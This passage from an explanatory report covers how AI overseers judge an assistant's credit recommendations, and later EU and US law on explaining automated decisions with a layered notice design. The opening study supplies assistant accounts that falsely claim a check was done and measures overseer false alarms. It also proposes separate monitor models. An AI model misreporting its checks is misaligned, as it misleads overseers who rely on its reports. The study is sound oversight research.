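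The researchers varied how much the assistant claimed to have checked. Some recommendations came with no account, and others with a four-step outline or a longer account that went through each criterion. The most elaborate version also claimed that the assistant had verified one particular criterion, and this claim was false whenever the recommendation was wrong. These accounts were *procedural traces*, written from templates to describe a careful check. They resemble a summary written for a reader more than a reasoning model's intermediate reasoning. The researchers also varied whether each review was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described. Repeating every combination three times gave 4,551 usable judgements.

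An overseer can go wrong either because it can't tell good work from bad or because it is too quick to reject or accept. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study people watching for faint signals, separates the two. Here a *hit* is the rejection of a flawed recommendation, and a *false alarm* is the rejection of a sound one. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. *Sensitivity* measures how well the overseer tells the two kinds apart:

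d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The *decision criterion* measures how readily it rejects anything:

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A negative c means a tendency to reject. Suppose the lender's AI overseer checks equal numbers of flawed and sound recommendations. The table shows its normal performance and two ways that performance could get worse.

| Overseer | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
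|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| More suspicious | 97.7% | 50% | 74% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Less able | 74% | 26% | 74% | 1.3 | 0 |

In the second row, z(hits) is about 2 and z(false alarms) is 0, so d′ = 2 − 0 = 2 and c = −½ (2 + 0) = −1. Accuracy falls to 74% in both of the worse cases, but the suspicious overseer needs a higher threshold for rejecting, while the less able one may need replacing.

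Chen and colleagues found that overseers caught at least 99% of the errors whatever account they saw. But when the reviews carried no labels, some overseers rejected far more sound work as the account became more elaborate. Many people fear the opposite, that an impressive account will make an overseer gullible.

| AI overseer | No account | Most elaborate account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
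| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 | 22% and 26%, in one order or the other | 30% and 37% |

In the pooled unlabelled cases of all five overseers, false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most elaborate one, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Sensitivity did not fall (d′ went from 2.4 to 2.7), but the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58. The estimates of d′ are rough because z is infinite when an overseer catches every error, so the researchers had to apply a standard correction.

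In about 60% of the false alarms without labels, the overseer's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated that complaint and cut the false-alarm rate for the most elaborate accounts to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B, 54% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 30% for Gemma-3-27B. The rates still rose as accounts became more detailed. Chen and colleagues suggest that a long list of claimed checks leads some overseers to treat anything unproven as wrong. Confidence scores did not help identify the mistakes of the worst overseer, Qwen3-Next-80B, which reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected sound work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it.

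False alarms can do harm. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Chen and colleagues calculate that, when half the recommendations are flawed, giving the overseer a detailed account is worthwhile only if missing an error is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

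The lender's balance would be worse, because only one refusal in ten is wrong. At the same rates, 1,000 refusals would produce 1.4 more caught errors and 189 more false alarms. If a wrong refusal costs an applicant five hours and a member of staff needs 12 minutes to clear each false alarm, the lender would spend about 38 hours to save applicants seven hours.

The study was limited to one kind of task, and its two steadiest overseers came from the same developer. The evidence of each error was always in view, so the study doesn't show whether a polished account could hide an error that takes more effort to find.

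Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the account before the overseer judges the work. This seems to contradict the advice to have monitors read traces, since the manager's note might appear only there. To do both, they suggest splitting the job between two models. At the lender, one would read the traces for signs of misconduct, and the other would judge each refusal from the applicant's file without seeing the first model's reasons.

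## How do laws and designs give different audiences different explanations?

The invented lender could send its reasons for a refusal to the applicant, his debt adviser, a regulator or nobody, but the law partly determines who must receive them. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data, and the AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Other laws cover particular industries. The table lists the main rules on explanations as they stood in December 2026.

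| Recipient | Rule | What the recipient gets | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An account of the logic behind an automated decision | Applies |
| Decision subject | AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies, but probably of little use yet |
| Decision subject | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The main reasons for a credit refusal | Applies |
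| Operator and overseer | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions for the system, and the means to override it | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| Proxy | GDPR, Article 80 | The power to complain on someone's behalf | Applies |
| Proxy | EU Platform Work Directive | A detailed account of the systems that manage workers | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Auditor | EU Digital Services Act | Access to the data of very large online platforms | Applies |

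### A phone contract for ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading judgment on what a decision subject can demand under the GDPR. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough.

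CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this did not explain how the agency had reached the score. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the agency had done enough, although it had sent her nothing new.

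CK challenged the city's decision in court, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert said the agency had to give her at least the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to want a check, because the score the agency had sent CK showed very good credit standing, while the refusal rested on an assessment that she couldn't pay 10 euros a month.

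In February 2025, more than five years after the first Austrian judgment, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The right exists mainly so that they can give their own view and contest the result. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, but an organisation can't refuse to explain a decision because its system is complex.

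The Court suggested that a counterfactual might be enough in CK's case, so the Vienna court could accept an account of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. "An income of 42 would have been enough" has this form. But the Court also required that the person be able to understand which of their data the system used. A letter from the invented lender that mentioned only income would probably fall short, because the applicant would not learn that the system had also used his address.

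He may get more help from his right to see his data. The Court pointed out that the GDPR separately entitles people to see the personal data an organisation holds about them, so that they can check it. A copy of his file would show the rural address he left last year, regardless of how the lender explained its scoring.

The Court ruled that an organisation claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The ruling did not entitle CK to the formula, but the agency could no longer decide on its own to withhold it.

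The right to an explanation, unlike the right to see one's own data, applies only if the decision is *solely* automated. An earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA closed one loophole. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that an agency's score can itself count as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to accept or reject a customer. Without that ruling, an agency could say it had only produced a number, while the lender said its staff had made the decision. It is less clear whether the right applies if the invented lender calculates its own score and a loan officer considers every case.

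### The AI Act after the omnibus

Article 86 of the AI Act was written for cases like that. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. Someone affected by such a decision can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, confirms in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

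According to BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group for more than 40 national consumer organisations, Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already provides an explanation. An applicant refused automatically would therefore rely on the GDPR, while one refused by the loan officer might need Article 86.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), usually called the AI omnibus. It did not change the wording of Article 86 or the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. But it postponed the sections that classify high-risk systems and set the requirements for them. For credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, these sections apply from 2 December 2027.

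Article 86 seems to have applied since August, but anyone who tried to use it in December 2026 would meet objections. The right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply yet, so a lender could argue that it has no such system until they do.

The second objection may last longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This seems to exempt every credit-scoring system now in use until somebody redesigns it. The omnibus also extends the exemption to later copies of the same type and model, so a lender could install an old model in 2029 and still be exempt. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change. A court might read these provisions more generously to applicants,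 but someone refused a loan today can't count on Article 86.

The postponed sections also contain the rules for operators and overseers. Article 13 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that the organisation using it can interpret its output. The supplier must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limits and the circumstances in which it may fail. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the omnibus delayed both articles without changing them.

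Together, the two articles give the loan officer something close to a global explanation and the power to disagree, but no more time to use either. The omnibus also weakened a staff training duty that already applied. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently and need only support them in developing that understanding, according to the think tank FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

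Someone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. Governments were supposed to designate these authorities by August 2025. When FPF checked in mid-2026, only a limited number of countries had given the European Commission a contact point, including Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania.

### Credit refusals in the United States

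American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rules that implement it, require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal, usually within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

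These notices can be very short. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. For example, the lender can cite "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or too long. Unlike the EU right, the duty covers refusals by people as well as by machines, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that a decision was solely automated.

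The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. This is again a choice of baseline, and it can change which reasons the lender picks. Suppose the invented lender has these averages.

| | Income | Debt | Address |
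|---|---|---|---|
| Points of the refused applicant | 15 | −3 | −8 |
| Average points of all applicants | 22 | −3 | −4 |
| His shortfall against all applicants | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Average points of those who just passed | 16 | −3 | −2 |
| His shortfall against those who just passed | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The first method identifies income as the main reason, and the second identifies address. A notice would have room for both if there were only three inputs, but with 200 inputs and room for four reasons, the lender's choice of method could determine whether the applicant is told about his address.

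In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, issued guidance for lenders that use complex algorithms. They must give specific reasons even if their models are hard to interpret, and may not tick the nearest item on a sample form if it isn't the real reason. The bureau can easily withdraw guidance, as it did with dozens of documents on various subjects in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain because it comes from the statute and Regulation B.

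### What the law gives proxies and auditors

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person appoint a non-profit organisation active in data protection to complain to an authority or go to court for them. Countries may also let such organisations complain without anyone's instructions. The article lets these proxies act but does not entitle them to their own explanation of the decision. The debt adviser at a small charity may not qualify, and would have to work from whatever her client obtains or authorises the lender to send her.

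The Platform Work Directive goes much further for people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Article 9 requires a platform to give workers a concise account of the automated systems that directly affect them, including the main factors and their relative importance. The platform must also give workers' representatives a comprehensive and detailed account of all relevant systems before introducing them. Workers can ask for the detailed version too, so they don't have to trust their representative's summary.

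The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. When a platform suspends someone's account, it must also give that person written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. No comparable rule requires a lender to give debt advisers advance notice of a new scoring system or to pay for someone to examine it.

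EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. A directive generally can't be enforced directly against a private company, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline has to wait for the national law or rely on the GDPR in the meantime.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires them to give individuals and auditors different information. When a platform restricts a user's post or account, it must give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. Platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database, where anyone can look for patterns. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo an independent audit every year and give the auditors the data they need. Approved researchers can apply for access to internal data to study certain risks to society.

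A lender falls outside most of this, but public bodies can still examine it. The GDPR gives data protection authorities access to all the information they need for their work. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, as amended by the omnibus, a body that enforces equality law can ask the market surveillance authority for a system's documentation. If the authority doesn't have the documentation, it must request it from the supplier or the lender where necessary. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman would be an obvious candidate to use this power. The article also preserves any power such bodies already have to question companies directly, so going through the authority need not slow her down.

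The omnibus gives the European Commission's AI Office even stronger powers, but only over certain systems, such as those built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. The office can order access and explanations, appoint outside auditors, and fine a company for misleading answers. A refused applicant who gets a misleading answer must first prove that it is misleading.

A new rule in the omnibus also makes it easier to audit systems for bias, though it doesn't require such audits. Companies may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, subject to safeguards. An auditor needs data on people's ethnicity, for example, to compare how a system treats different ethnic groups.

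### Whether an explanation for lay people helps them object

Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, argues that the judgment for CK could make decisions harder to contest, although it appears to favour decision subjects. In his account, the Court excluded technical information that a lay person couldn't follow, including the formula. The organisation therefore writes the explanation and chooses what to include, and it has an interest in avoiding blame. The person may feel reassured but have nothing that would help them challenge the decision.

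Like Bordt and colleagues, he worries that one model can yield contradictory explanations, and he adds that the law provides a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. He also expects companies to use the trade secrets procedure to cause delay, because the authorities and courts that must examine the claims are already overwhelmed.

His reading of the judgment is a little too harsh. The Court held that *merely* sending a complex formula is not enough, so a company may still send the formula with a plain explanation, and a court may order more. The Court also imposed at least a duty to be accurate, because it told Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had actually reached the result behind the refusal, and not just the favourable one it had shown to CK.

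Metikoš is right that CK has no good way to check whether the agency has met this duty. The expert in Vienna had proposed giving her the formula and a year of scores so that she could check. The Court treated the right to check one's own data as a separate matter and did not grant a general right to verify the explanation. CK may have to go back to court to find out whether a second account from the agency is also inaccurate.

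BEUC reads the same judgment much more hopefully. It argues that an explanation must contain whatever a person needs to recognise a breach of their rights, and that this principle should also apply to Article 86. The person might learn that nobody had supervised the system effectively, that the company had used biased data, or that it had never properly tested the system, and could then complain to the market surveillance authority. BEUC wants official guidelines that tell companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they think they owe no explanation.

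BEUC also expects companies to avoid discriminatory criteria if they know they will have to disclose their criteria. This is plausible, and it answers part of Metikoš's objection, because a requirement to explain decisions can improve a system before any applicant reads an explanation. But BEUC campaigned for Article 86, and its position paper contains no evidence of how large the effect is.

The weak point in BEUC's case is that it expects one explanation to be short and clear enough for the applicant to understand, yet detailed enough for him to detect poor testing or ineffective supervision. The invented lender is unlikely to admit in a refusal letter that its reviewer catches only five in fifty errors. If it sent its test reports instead, few applicants could tell whether the tests were adequate. BEUC's own members could, but in the paper, BEUC mostly asks for the information to go to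 the consumer.

Metikoš would rather use Article 86 to require models that people can interpret directly, and to open systems to critical outsiders as far as possible. Interpretable models would make the lender's reasons easier to check, though not for an applicant who sees only the lender's letter. Opening systems to outsiders is more useful, and it is compatible with what BEUC wants. A plain notice is much less likely to pacify applicants if someone independent can compare it with what the system did.

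### Three layers from one record

An organization can keep a single record of each decision and draw a different explanation from it for each audience. The Platform Work Directive already has two such layers, a concise account for workers and a detailed one for their representatives. The hypothetical lender could have three: a notice for the applicant, a file for the applicant's chosen proxy, and a log for auditors.

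When the lender scores an application, its software saves the inputs and where each came from, the version of the formula, the points, the result, and the effect of changing each input. Nobody writes the layers separately. Each one shows part of the same record, in a form that suits its reader. For the applicant with the outdated address, the notice could read:

> We refused your loan because you scored 4 and needed 10. We used your income (30,000 euros), your debt (10,000 euros) and your address, which we have as rural. With an urban address, or an income of 42,000 euros, you would have got the loan. If any of these facts is wrong, you can call us by 31 January, and a member of staff who can change the decision will check it. You can also ask for the full file or have us send it to an adviser.

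The notice lists every input, as the Court of Justice requires, and the single changes that would have reversed the result. It ends with what he can do. The other two layers give the same facts in more detail.

| In the record | In the notice | In the proxy's file | In the audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address used | Rural | Rural, copied from a customer register two years ago | Rural, with the source and date |
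| Effect of the address | An urban address would have been enough | −8 points; 12 points with an urban address | Result with the address switched, for every application |
| Version of the formula | Left out | Version number and date | Version number, with a copy that the auditor can run |
| Applicant's identity | His name | His name | A number, with the key kept separately |
| Later events | Left out | His complaint and the reply | Complaints, corrections and repayments, for every application |
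| Notice sent | – | A copy | A copy |

An adviser who sees from the date in the proxy's file that her client's address is two years old will ask whether he has moved, even if he missed the mistake in the notice. The loan officer's screen could show the same date, since it takes a second to read and is more likely to expose an error than a list of points.

The last row lets the auditor check the notices as well as the decisions. If she switches the addresses and finds 90 rural applicants whom the lender refused only because of their address, she can count how many of their notices included the address. If only 30 did, the lender left the decisive fact out of the other 60. No individual applicant or debt adviser could discover that, but the auditor can do so in a few minutes because the log contains copies of the notices.

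Layering alone doesn't answer Metikoš's objection, because the lender still designs the short notice and most people will probably read nothing else. If the address appeared only in the proxy's file, the notice would be the kind of sedative he describes. The notice should therefore follow a fixed rule, such as naming every input and the smallest change to each that would be enough to change the decision. If there were hundreds of inputs, the notice couldn't name them all, so the rule would have to set an order that the lender can't alter from case to case.

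### Cost, secrecy and contradictions

Most of the effort goes into building the record. Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 people a year and a member of staff needs 30 minutes to compile a proxy's file by hand. Files for everyone would take 500 hours a year. If 12% of refused applicants asked for one, the same share that appeal refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers, the files would take 60 hours. Software that compiled them from the record might take 200 hours to build, which it would save in a little over three years. After that, a file for every refused applicant would take almost no staff time, though the notice should stay short for those who don't want the file.

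Keeping records for a long time creates a privacy risk, since each one contains facts about somebody's finances, but deleting them early destroys evidence. Once the postponed rules apply, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. CK was still in court more than five years after the first ruling in her favour, so if the agency had deleted its log after six months, she could not have used it. The lender could keep full records until the deadline for complaints has passed, and longer for any decision in dispute.

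Confidentiality is a harder problem because the detailed layers can reveal the model. A proxy's file that lists 15 points for an income of 30, −3 for a debt of 10 and −8 for a rural address nearly reveals the invented lender's formula, which a competitor could copy. The problem is smaller for a model with thousands of weights, because a few files would reveal very little.

The lender could ask the adviser to keep the file confidential, and take any dispute about its contents to the data protection authority. EU trade secrets law offers a model for such disputes. In lawsuits over a secret, a judge can restrict documents to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. A similar rule would let the applicant's lawyer check the formula without making it public. But the lender should have to show what harm disclosure would do, because lenders could also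 use secrecy to hide problems.

Other applicants also need protection, because the audit log contains everyone's data and replacing names with numbers doesn't always hide who they are. An auditor can work on the lender's computers and take away only totals. The lender can keep the key that links numbers to names, so that it can identify people if the auditor finds that some deserve a new decision.

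The layers can also contradict each other, as CK's documents did when one showed good credit standing and another showed the opposite. Drawing every layer from one record makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the lender refuses the applicant on Monday, the applicant corrects his address on Wednesday, and his adviser requests the file on Friday. If the software recalculates the score, the adviser's file will show 12 points and an approval, while the applicant's notice shows 4 points and a refusal. The lender should keep Monday's record and add the correction as a new entry.

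Explanations can also conflict more subtly if they use different baselines. The notice might compare the applicant with an urban applicant and list his address as a reason, while the file compares him with a rural applicant and lists only his income. Both calculations would be correct, but the adviser might waste time working out why they differ. The lender should therefore set one baseline in the record and state it in every layer that uses it. If a language model turns the record into prose, the lender also needs to check that every fact in the notice appears in the record, because the model can easily add a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

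If the layers disagree, the lender shouldn't be able to rely on whichever suits it. A fair rule would let the applicant rely on the notice until the lender corrects it in writing, and would extend his deadline from the date of the correction. He based his choices on that notice, and only the lender could have checked it.

### Testing each layer on its reader

A lender can judge a notice better by testing what applicants can do with it than by asking whether they found it clear, because people often feel that they understand an explanation that contains nothing useful. The notice should help applicants spot mistakes in the information about them and decide whether to complain.

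Suppose the lender tests a short notice on 200 volunteers and a two-page notice on another 200. Each notice describes an imaginary refusal using the volunteer's own details, but half of the notices get one detail wrong. The results might look like this.

| | Reported a detail that was wrong | Complained though every detail was right |
|---|---|---|
| Short notice | 60 out of 100 | 15 out of 100 |
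| Two-page notice | 35 out of 100 | 5 out of 100 |

The lender might prefer the longer notice because it produces fewer complaints of both kinds. But suppose that 100 of its 1,000 refusals a year depend on a wrong detail, and that each of these harms the applicant as much as losing five hours would. The short notice would expose 25 more of these errors, which is worth 125 hours to the applicants. It would also produce 90 more complaints from the other 900 people, which would take the lender 18 hours to answer at 12 minutes each.

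Volunteers probably read more carefully than someone who has just been refused a loan, so the lender should also track what happens after it sends real notices. It could record how many complaints lead to a different decision, and check a random sample of unchallenged refusals for wrong details. If it finds many, the notice isn't working, even if few people complain.

The proxy's file needs a different test. The lender could give debt advisers 20 old files, ten with good grounds for a challenge and ten without, and measure how many they sort correctly and how long they take. The advisers should be from outside the lender, and at least some should be new to its files. If they find the grounds only after an hour with each file, the file contains the facts they need but should present them in a different order.

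To check the audit log, somebody could add a rule to a test copy of the system, such as a deduction for rural applicants with incomes under 35, and generate a year of invented decisions. An auditor who didn't know about the rule would then try to find it, reproduce the decisions and list the people it harmed. If she found the rule but couldn't list the people, the lender would know that the log lacked a link to their files and could add one before a real audit.
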